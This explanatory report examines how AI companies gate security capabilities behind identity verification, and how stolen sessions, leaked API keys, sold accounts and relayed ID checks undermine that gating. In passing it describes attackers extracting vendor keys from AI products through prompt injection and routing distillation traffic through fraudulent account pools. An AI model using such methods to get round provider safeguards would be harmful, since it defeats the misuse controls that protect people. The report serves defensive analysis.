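# AI misuse safeguards that rely on knowing the user, and what happens when accounts are stolen

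## What does a safeguard assume when it trusts an account?

AI companies increasingly decide what a model will do based on who is asking. This matters most in computer security, where a request often reads the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, since code that demonstrates a software flaw also exploits it. Customers who show who they are and what work they do can join a trusted-access programme, which gives them a model with fewer restrictions and refusals. Such a programme may have several access tiers, each with its own entry conditions and permissions. Customers whose accounts look suspicious may have to produce an identity document or lose the account. These identity-based controls make decisions based on the account's registered owner, so they work only while that owner is the person sending the requests.

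Suppose a security researcher has passed an AI company's vetting. The company has checked her passport and a live selfie, and the model now answers questions from her that it would refuse from a stranger. She downloads demonstration code for a newly published software flaw, as people in her job do all the time. The code works, but it also installs malware that copies the contents of her browser, including the string of data that keeps her signed in to her AI account. Someone in another country can now use that string to send requests under her name and with her permissions, although every fact the company checked about her is still true.

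The researcher is invented, but booby-trapped code and stolen logins like those in her story are real. In *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), the bug-bounty platform YesWeHack and the security firm Sekoia describe booby-trapped demonstration code that attackers have aimed at vulnerability researchers since late 2025. UT Austin's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) reports that the code looked like ordinary exploit demos but quietly installed a backdoor. In August, Zorz's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026) reported that Anthropic was signing customers out because malware had stolen their sessions. The invented case connects the two only by giving the infected person a vetted account. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, describes compromised accounts as the most obvious way into a trusted-access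 programme.

### The chain from person to request

A person is connected to a request through a verified identity, an account, a credential, and a session or key, in that order. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of who is connecting, such as a password or a passkey. The provider's server receives only the request and the session or key attached to it. It looks up the account that the session or key belongs to and applies that account's permissions. To conclude anything about the person, the provider has to work backwards from the request, one step at a time.

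| Link | What the provider checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Person to verified identity | That the document is genuine and the face matches | At enrolment, rarely again |
| Verified identity to account | That the approval goes on the right account | At approval |
| Account to credential | That the customer adding a password, passkey or key controls the account | At set-up or replacement |
| Credential to session | That the party connecting holds the credential | At login |
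| Session or key to request | That the token or key is valid | At every request |

Identity verification is a check, usually at enrolment, that a person or organisation is who it claims to be. Banks call the wider duty "know your customer", or KYC. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The prompt can appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity checks. After the check, the evidence starts to age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the digital identity rules for federal agencies, tells operators in its *Identity Proofing Requirements* to document when a user must be verified again. Its examples are account recovery, an abandoned account and regulatory recertification, none of which is triggered by months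 of ordinary use.

A company then has to attach its approval to identifiers, because a computer cannot attach a permission to a human being. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of the form for requesting trusted access in cybersecurity, includes English terms that define the approved credentials as an organisation ID, API keys and particular user IDs.

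Authentication checks that the party connecting holds the account's credential. It is separate from verification, though people often confuse the two. Biometric Update, a trade publication, puts them at different stages: identity proofing connects a real-world person to the account, and a hardware passkey protects that account at later logins. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of something bound to the account, in order to demonstrate that one is the account's owner. Inferring that whoever holds the credential is the owner assumes that people keep their credentials to themselves.

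Stronger login makes the inference safer, but it is still an inference from control of a credential. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out three levels of confidence that the person logging in controls the credential. The lowest accepts a password alone. The middle level requires multi-factor authentication, which combines two different kinds of proof, typically a password the user knows and a code or key from a device the user has. The top level requires a cryptographic key that can't be exported from its hardware. The key must also be phishing-resistant, meaning it works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful.

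### Why a copied session skips the login

Touching a hardware key before every message would be tedious, and NIST argues for sessions on the grounds that constant demands for proof push users into workarounds that defeat the purpose of authentication. So after a successful login, the service gives the browser a session token, a string that stands in for the login from then on, usually in the form of a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* requires the continuity of a session to be based on possession of such a secret. Many of these secrets are bearer tokens, which means that anyone who presents the string can pass as the logged-in user.

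An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. *User Profiles* (2025) reports that infostealers commonly target browser profiles, the folders where a browser keeps its user's data, and that browser makers have responded by encrypting cookies. Infostealers steal indiscriminately. Anthropic's notice to Claude customers whose sessions had leaked described general-purpose malware that had probably taken the Claude session along with much else, and one customer traced the infection to a pirated game. Two-factor authentication did not protect these customers because, as Zorz explains, it guards the login, which they had already completed. When a thief presents the stolen cookie, the server treats the request as coming from a user who has already signed in.

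Okta, which sells login software and so has an interest in the matter, also says that passkeys have made password-based takeovers harder but do not stop someone from using a stolen token or key. This problem is worse for vetted users because, under NIST's rules, a session should inherit the assurance level of the login that started it. If our researcher signed in with a hardware key, her session counts as a hardware-key session, and so does the thief's copy. *B.6 Session Management*, NIST's guidance for the previous edition of its rules, had already called the ability to hijack a session as damaging as a failure of authentication.

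The exposure window is the time between the theft of a credential and the moment it stops working. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack techniques, gives the life of the cookie as the limit. For its lowest level, NIST recommends a fresh login at least every 30 days. For two-factor sessions it recommends one every 24 hours and after an hour without activity, and at the top level it requires one every 12 hours. Consumer services can allow much longer sessions, and Okta notes that some tokens remain valid for months or even years. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) gives a narrower exposure window as the reason for shortening sessions. A provider can also end sessions itself, as Anthropic did when it signed the affected customers out. But Anthropic warned them that the malware was still on their machines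 and could copy the next session just as easily, so it advised them to clean the computer before changing their passwords.

Some tokens are hard to cancel. A common format stores the user's permissions in the token itself, with a cryptographic signature, so a server can read them without checking a central list of sessions. A server that doesn't check the list will normally accept a cancelled token until it expires. Services limit the damage by making these tokens last only minutes and renewing them with a longer-lived token, which malware can also steal.

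An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service without a login, with the use charged to the key's owner. Programs run unattended, so nobody is there to supply a second factor, and the key serves as both password and session. Developers often leave keys in plain text in configuration files, and Okta reports that newer infostealers search specifically for those files. Owners can make a copied key less useful by capping its spending or restricting it to known network addresses. Without such limits, anyone with a copy can do whatever the key allows.

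Access tokens let an application act for a user after a login, and they may last long after the user has left. NIST forbids services from treating a token as a sign that the user is present unless other signals support it. An identity-based control that grants wide permissions to whatever carries a valid token makes almost the same inference that NIST forbids.

### Five ways the link breaks

In an account takeover, someone uses a real customer's account without permission. Key theft does the same damage through a stolen API key, and the thief doesn't have to log in to the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case in which an intruder used a victim's stolen AI key against other organisations for about three weeks.

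Sometimes an authorised person shares their access. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reached Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only for limited testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group also had to guess the model's location, using earlier leaks, and did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to share or sell approved access and require them to report suspected unauthorised use immediately, but the reporting rule helps only if the customer is willing to admit what happened.

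When a verified account is sold, the account holder is not a victim. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes sellers who offer bank accounts that have already passed identity checks, along with the linked email and supporting documents. An AI account that has passed a check could be sold the same way. Some buyers never handle an account and instead use a reseller, which sells access to AI models through accounts it does not own or has obtained by fraud.

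Trust in an account fails from the start if the applicant enrols under a false identity, either stolen or synthetic (put together from real and invented details). NIST requires operators to check death records for this reason, and mentions exploitation by close relatives as one thing the check can catch. Once a false identity passes enrolment, every later check will confirm it.

These differences determine which defences can work. A stolen account has an honest owner, who may notice a strange conversation or bill and whose past use the provider can compare with new activity. Tying the credential to one device, called device binding, would make the thief's copy fail elsewhere. It would do little about a contractor who willingly signs in and hands over the laptop. Bought and falsely enrolled accounts have no honest owner, and perhaps no honest history, so the provider has to catch them at enrolment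 or from the requests made through them. Account takeover and key theft are the hardest test of trust in accounts, because the vetting was right and the customer did nothing dishonest.

### Who is asking, and what they ask

Behavioural controls are safeguards that respond to what a user is doing, or how that differs from the account's past use, rather than to who the user is. Examples include a filter that refuses to write ransomware for anybody and an alarm that triggers when an account switches overnight from marketing copy to network intrusion.

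Real systems mix the two kinds. Risk-based authentication scores each login by how unusual it looks and asks for further proof when the score is high, so behaviour helps decide whether users are who they claim to be. NIST allows this, for example when a login comes from an unexpected place, but such signals cannot replace an authentication factor. After login, NIST lets the service decide whether to watch the session for signs of fraud, so the monitoring that could catch a copied token is optional. It can also fail, since Okta reports that thieves can disguise where they are connecting from.

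A trusted-access programme combines them in the opposite way, because a verified identity loosens the behavioural filter. OpenAI does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other cyber safeguards. Whether those are enough to stop misuse of a hijacked account depends on how many stay on for vetted accounts. A thief who takes over our researcher's account may face fewer filters than on an ordinary account, depending on which ones the company left on for her.

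Behavioural alarms produce many false alarms for each real one when the base rate, the share of sessions that are actually stolen, is low. If one session in ten thousand is stolen, an alarm that goes off on one honest session in a hundred will produce about a hundred false alarms for each stolen session, and most of the people it interrupts will be paying customers at work.

Much therefore depends on the facts. What do the checks behind wider access establish, and about whom? How do thieves get AI accounts and keys, and what have they done with them so far? Could providers make a stolen token or key useless, or must they learn to detect impostors, as webmail services and card issuers have tried to do for years with mixed success? A model provider sees whole conversations, which may or may not be better evidence than a bank has. If some impostors will always get through, how much access should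 a verified identity give?

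## Who gets wider access to AI models, and what do the identity checks establish?

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a trusted-access programme for computer security, and by December 2026 the two are similar. Anyone can use the general models, which refuse many security requests. Vetted customers get fewer refusals, and organisations that do authorised penetration testing professionally can apply for wider access still. The companies differ in how much evidence they require and how many people one approval can cover, and both differences matter when someone steals an account.

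### OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an "identity and trust-based framework" for requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", which defenders and attackers both make. OpenAI expected its automated monitors for suspicious requests to get in the way of honest researchers. Knowing who the customer was was meant to distinguish defenders from attackers when the wording of a request could not.

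In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's argument was partly about fairness. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company says it wants to avoid choosing arbitrarily who gets access, so it prefers "clear, objective criteria" such as strong identity verification, which it can automate. Checking that a passport is genuine leaves less room for favouritism than having a human reviewer judge someone's intentions. But a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, which the company needs to know.

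Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants, including Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI also gave the new model to government AI-testing bodies in the United States and Britain. The identity of members like these is not in doubt, so the checks matter most for the thousands of individuals and small firms that OpenAI has never heard of.

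Since August the programme has had two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems, and it gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security. Every Red organisation can use one of these, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its successor, which OpenAI introduced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires further approval.

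An individual can apply only for Blue. Applicants must secure their account, which includes registering a physical security key, before OpenAI opens the identity check. They need a paid plan and must be at least 18, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Passing the check does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to security in general. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification.

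Organisations take a longer route. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form, and Persona, a firm that runs identity checks for other businesses, emails the contact named on it to complete a "know your business" check, the corporate version of KYC. OpenAI then reviews the company's suitability and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. On the form, OpenAI also tells the submitter to expect a government ID check. After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for the approved users or for particular API projects.

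The number of vetted accounts is likely to grow. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic used to run two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals a single level of wider access to other models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The conditions below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's equivalent.

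| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Who has access after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Defence: confirming reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, organisations, governments | The individual, or the users and API projects that an administrator switches on |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Authorised attack testing and vulnerability research | Businesses and enterprises | The users and API projects that an administrator switches on |
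| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Defence: security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations; an individual's approval covers only that person |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attack testing, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 users |

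For Defense Access, Anthropic verifies the person or business, asks what security work they do and has them accept its terms. An organisation must also attest that it protects its logins and keys in some basic ways. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is enough time to check a document and a business register but probably not to ask other people about the applicant.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. An in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a paid bug-bounty scheme that has run for at least a year. The team must name its lead, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also needs certified staff, published work or a redacted test report.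 An outside testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof needs two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic aims to decide these cases in two weeks, but demand has made reviews take longer.

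Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is authorized to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and it has to list what it can't do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself, since most operators only need to defend their grid.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry or a certification body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This guards well against forged paperwork but less well against someone posing as a real firm, who can link to that firm's public registry entries. The published requirements tie an applicant to the firm mainly through an email address on the firm's domain, if it has one, and the applicant's own identity document.

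The caps of 75 and 25 limit how many accounts a single approval can expose. Anthropic counts every administrator towards the cap and admits only people from the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no such cap by default, and on Anthropic's Team subscription it applies to every user in the organisation. A thief can then get the access with any user's login, and the easiest one to steal may belong to someone who never does security work. Companies on an Enterprise plan can avoid this by assigning the access to particular roles.

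Both companies also try to stop unvetted people from reaching the less restricted model through a vetted customer's product. OpenAI bars Daybreak from anything that outside customers use and sends firms with such products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves services individually, on condition that the firm's clients never direct the model or see its raw output. It isn't yet accepting applications for products in which clients write their own prompts. Approval also covers only one subject, so a vetted penetration tester is still subject to the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

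### What approval changes in the model's answers

Classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic, may block an ordinary user's security request, or the model itself may decline it because its developers trained it to. The lower access tiers mostly relax the classifiers. For the upper tier, OpenAI has trained different models.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in a popular web framework. When a user asked for working code to demonstrate the flaw, the default GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live address using the exploit. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber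 built the attack and tried it on a local test machine.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model behind Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for its predecessor.

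The test measures how often a model complies with requests, not how well it carries them out. In OpenAI's other results, the specialised model was better at turning known flaws into working attacks and at finding serious new ones. But the general model with Blue access did best on a harder exploit-writing test under its standard limits, and also scored higher on finding flaws and writing them up. These results suggest that much of what Red access adds is fewer refusals. If so, an impostor on a Red account gets a model roughly as skilled as the public one, but without most of the refusals.

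Blue access has become less useful since then. On its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few hold it as an exception, so an independent researcher with Blue approval gets the same refusals from these models as a user with no approval. Older models such as GPT-6 Sol still refuse Blue users less. Anthropic gives individuals wider access, letting those with Defense Access use Mythos models. A thief would therefore probably gain more from a lone researcher's account at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the most useful account to steal would belong to an employee of a Red organisation.

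### What the checks show, and about whom

Anthropic requires a physical ID that is undamaged and in date, and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Persona collects and keeps the images of the ID and the selfie, which Anthropic can consult, for example when it handles an appeal. A successful check shows that a living person who matched a genuine document was in front of a camera at the time, but it can't show that the person is honest or that the same person will be using the account later.

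In April 2025, a year before it started trusted access, OpenAI added a simpler verification step for organisations that use its models through the API, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reports that the check required a government-issued ID, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe compared it to the checks that cryptocurrency firms make against money laundering. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called it a "baby step", noting that it verifies an organisation rather than each of its users, and that criminals can get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential.

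Her first point still applies to the organisational routes. Anthropic checks the firm's registration and the identity of the person applying, and OpenAI does much the same, but the employer vouches for colleagues who join later. For its two upper tiers, Anthropic has the organisation attest that it runs background checks. This is useful, but Anthropic still relies on the penetration-testing firm to know about its staff.

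OpenAI partly makes up for this with contract terms. Customers in its programme promise that the information on the form is true and that they will report material changes. OpenAI also holds them responsible for everything done with the approved credentials, and requires them to cover third-party claims that arise from use in breach of the terms, without the usual limits on liability. These terms give customers a strong reason to choose users carefully. They may also make customers slower to report a theft, despite requiring immediate notice, because the report could be the first evidence in an expensive claim.

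Professional evidence has a different weakness because it mostly shows skill. Certificates, published research and credits for finding flaws prove that someone can break into systems, which criminals may also be able to prove. One of the data thieves in Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 claimed to have earned genuine bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A Chinese-speaking espionage group in the same report included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Anthropic doesn't describe either as an applicant for wider access. But part of each record would support an application, which is presumably why Anthropic also wants confirmation that someone in authority has approved each test.

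The checks can also go wrong by accident. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individuals, removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It apologised for what it called its own error, but did not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault had let through. OpenAI's rules do require a new identity check in some cases, such as when an individual loses approval because the account's security settings have lapsed.

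### Fraudulent accounts in bulk

The discussion so far assumes that applicants are genuine. Outside the vetted programmes, companies have plenty of experience with applicants who aren't, mostly people who want ordinary access that they can't get honestly or don't want to pay for.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese AI companies have wanted its answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic says these companies route their requests through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and that also use API keys stolen from real customers. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba used two main pools of such accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, disguised with home internet connections, throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the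 traffic quickly moved to the second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, used a proxy network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Over ten days, it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look normal for an honest customer. Anthropic's earlier disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

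Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, though it states high confidence in them. The account counts come from its own records and are harder to dispute. They show that an email address, a payment card and an apparent location are poor evidence of who a customer is when an adversary is well funded. They don't show that anyone got past a document check on this scale, because Anthropic does not report that the pooled accounts had passed one. Anthropic also had not seen distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the general public. Other intruders have already targeted vetted access, trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

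Okta's figures show the same pressure on sign-ups at a smaller company, an AI video service that offered free trials. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, counts more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, an average of over 400 each. Kirk, who works for Okta, says they happened in one month, but *Free tokens for sale*, the Okta technical report behind the article, dates the same attempts from June 2023 to July 2026. If the longer period is right, the average monthly rate was more than thirty times lower. Both sources count only attempts, so we can't tell from them how many accounts the bots opened.

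Some sellers present newly created accounts as better than hacked ones. One told Okta that its $40 "created" account was less likely to be shut down. The seller had a record of cheating customers, so the claim is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a created account has no honest owner to complain. Okta has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks, and it recommends that AI providers require them at registration. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have had no reason to use passkeys when so many services don't require them.

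### A genuine check in the wrong hands

Bulk registration relies on weak checks, but a Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 also found ways around strong ones. Part of its business was mass-producing accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, using bots that registered the accounts and passed the identity checks automatically. The group kept the verified accounts for later use.

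Anthropic reports that the group also sent people to lookalike verification pages that passed everything on to the real service. The victims held up their own documents, and the service correctly verified their identities. The criminals copied the documents and the verified session, which they then used from their own machines.

Better forgery detection would not have helped, because the document was genuine and the face matched it. The service had verified who was in front of the camera, but not whether that person was on the real site or who would control the session afterwards. A check can therefore succeed at the first link of the chain, from person to verified identity, and fail at the second, from identity to account.

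Anthropic doesn't name the service behind the copied pages, and the sign-up bots targeted exchanges and marketplaces. The group also spent part of the year attacking AI companies in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. In principle, the relay would work on any check that consists of a document and a selfie, so it is a risk for AI providers too. As more AI companies ask for ID during ordinary use, their customers will also find a fake request easier to believe.

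### Checking again when something looks wrong

Anthropic responds to the account pools by checking identity after sign-up as well. When its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Early on, in April 2026, a spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against them all together instead of one at a time.

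Demanding ID ought to work fairly well against a pool of accounts. An operator who can open thousands of accounts with throwaway email addresses would need thousands of physical documents and a matching person for each. If each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as under OpenAI's 2025 rule, a pool of 5,000 organisations would need 5,000 different people. A rich company might still pay for that, and relayed checks or willing sellers would supply some accounts. The demand for ID also comes only after something has looked suspicious, and an account that sends six requests a day shows little sign of misuse.

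Identity checks are much weaker when a thief has taken over a real customer's account. If the owner of a Claude account never had to show an ID and Anthropic now asks for one, the thief could in principle pass with their own passport, because there is no earlier record to compare it with. If the owner was vetted, a thief whose face doesn't match the record should fail, provided that the company compares the new check with the old one. Anthropic describes the check as confirming who the user is and mentions no such comparison.

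Even a careful comparison of face and ID would not stop someone using a stolen API key. The request for ID goes to the key's owner, who still controls the account. The owner's face matches their passport, so the account stays open, and the thief can keep using the key until somebody cancels it.

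## How are AI accounts and keys stolen and sold?

Stolen AI access comes mainly from computers infected with malware and from keys that customers have left where strangers can find them. The thieves rarely use everything they collect. They pass it on to people who sort, test and sell it, and the last buyer may be a programmer who wanted cheap tokens and doesn't know whose account is billed for them.

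### Infected computers and exposed keys

Infostealers usually get onto a computer through a download the victim wanted. Okta shows the data stolen from a Windows computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded an infected copy of a strategy game. The malware took ChatGPT session data from a third Chrome profile, so keeping an AI account in a separate profile does not protect it. Google began encrypting sensitive browser data in a new way in 2024, but Okta says malware developers quickly found ways around it.

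The stolen data often shows how the machine was infected. *Tracking What Works* (2026) uses 53,896 anonymised sets of stolen data from the summer of 2025, each with details of the machine, its browser history and a list of its files. A language model identifies the lure in each set, such as the name of the file the victim downloaded. Researchers can then identify a campaign by its successful lure.

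Specialists disagree on whether infostealer malware targets AI accounts in particular. According to Hurley's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*, which followed a February 2026 IBM report, Ryan Anschutz of IBM saw no sign that criminals were singling out AI desktop applications. An analyst at another firm had not seen infostealers aimed at language models, though he expected them. By September, Anthropic was reporting that access to AI had become the sole objective of multiple criminal groups. Both accounts may be right, since the trade seems to have changed during the year.

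Criminals can steal exposed keys without malware. Anthropic says resellers most commonly get stolen access from legitimate customers who have accidentally published a key or session token in public code, a mobile app, a website or a chatbot. Criminals search for these on a large scale. One French-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for secrets that developers had left in the code. The verified secrets, which included many kinds besides AI keys, went straight to a chat group with more than 100 categories.

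Other thieves target companies that build products on AI models, since such a company uses its own key from a model provider to serve all its customers. Anthropic saw several attackers extract keys from these products through prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a model reads). GTG-50020, the group that ran the copied verification pages, used this method to steal one AI vendor's keys for several providers. The vendor's test environment had given a model that read text from outsiders access to live keys. The group then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

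### Sorting and testing the haul

Criminals call the data from infected machines "logs" and trade it in bulk, typically with one folder per machine. They have more than they can use, and according to Okta, sellers give some away as samples to attract customers for weekly or monthly subscriptions. Much of the trade happens on the messaging service Telegram. *DarkGram* (2024) examines 690 posts in 69 Telegram channels that claimed to share stolen logins. About 88 per cent of the posts offered usernames and passwords, and 12 per cent offered session cookies. Of the 690 posts, 173 also included instructions for using the stolen data.

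Telegram is easy to join, but buyers there have little protection against being cheated. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) compares mainly Russian-speaking criminal channels with older criminal forums, and finds that Telegram has only a small fraction of the forums' mechanisms for building trust. It concludes that a newcomer who finds the channels by following links will find low-value trade at most, such as stolen data. AI logins suit this kind of trade because a buyer can test one in seconds and loses only a few dollars if it fails.

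Someone who wants only AI accounts has to pick them out of the other stolen data. Okta shows a log-sorting program with a panel for selecting session tokens from AI services. The buyer or thief then has to find out which tokens still work, and Kirk says some vendors advertise stolen tokens together with "checkers" that do this automatically. Anthropic describes intruders testing cloud keys in batches, trying credentials against live systems and grading them for resale. Live tests give the provider a chance to notice the theft because they send it requests, unlike programs that only read a token's expiry date.

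### What one free dump contained

On 2 August 2026, a Telegram channel released seven gigabytes of logs for free. They came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, and Okta searched them for AI-related tokens and keys. These are some of its counts of session cookies:

| Service | Unique session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all services) | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
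| Microsoft (all services) | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 |

About 7 per cent of the machines had Anthropic tokens, and 29 per cent of those tokens had not expired. OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted OpenAI's tokens separately. The logs held 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 555 signed tokens that probably gave access to AI services. Across both formats, 1,843 tokens had not expired.

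Okta also found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. It found far fewer keys than sessions, presumably because most of the infected computers did not belong to developers.

Okta concludes that AI-related session tokens were on the majority of infected machines. This is true only if Google tokens count as AI-related. A Google login covers email, documents and Gemini, so a person whose Google token was stolen may never have used Gemini. Among companies that sell mainly AI, Anthropic has the largest share in the table, at 7 per cent.

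The dump is a single sample, and a seller has little reason to give away its best data. Okta used expiry dates to infer which session tokens still worked, but a token can stop working sooner if the customer signs out or the provider cancels it. Some employers also watch for leaked logs and lock the affected accounts. The 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens are therefore an upper limit on how many of these sessions a thief could have used on the day of the release. Okta sells products that detect stolen sessions, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

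### Why a count of 300,000 credentials says little

IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports a much larger number, more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale on the dark web in 2025. The same page says that "none of the credentials posted were still valid" and that they matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier. So the count mostly reflects old stock that sellers were still offering. Anschutz told Hurley that the volume was consistent with the year before.

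The count also can't show whether thieves prefer ChatGPT to other services. IBM looked for Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity credentials too, but many services let customers sign in through another company, such as Google, so the stolen data may not include a separate password for the service. ChatGPT could dominate such a list because more of its users had created a password.

The number of credentials for sale doesn't show how many people are affected, because the same login can appear in several collections. A listing also doesn't show that anyone bought the login or got into the account. Sellers' advertised totals are poor evidence too. In February 2025, for example, one seller posted samples and claimed to have 20 million accounts.

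IBM's finding of stale credentials and Okta's finding of unexpired tokens are compatible if the value of stolen credentials depends on their age. Measuring how quickly buyers act would require data on sales rather than listings, and security vendors seldom have sales data.

### How fast stolen profiles sell

*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020), by two researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology, uses data collected inside a criminal market. It describes an invite-only Russian platform that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. Each profile contained one victim's passwords and cookies, along with details of their browser and computer that helped the buyer pass as the victim when a website checked whether a login looked suspicious. The platform updated profiles when, for example, the victim changed a password, and it supplied a browser extension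 for using them.

It sold each profile only once, which matters because several thieves using the same login can make it useless to one another. Each profile disappeared from the list once sold, so the researchers could also count sales.

Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, followed the market for 161 days in the first half of 2021. Each night, their software recorded a random quarter of the new profiles, then checked over the next six days which ones had disappeared. They allowed for profiles that buyers had only reserved for half an hour, and used a statistical model to fill in days when data collection failed.

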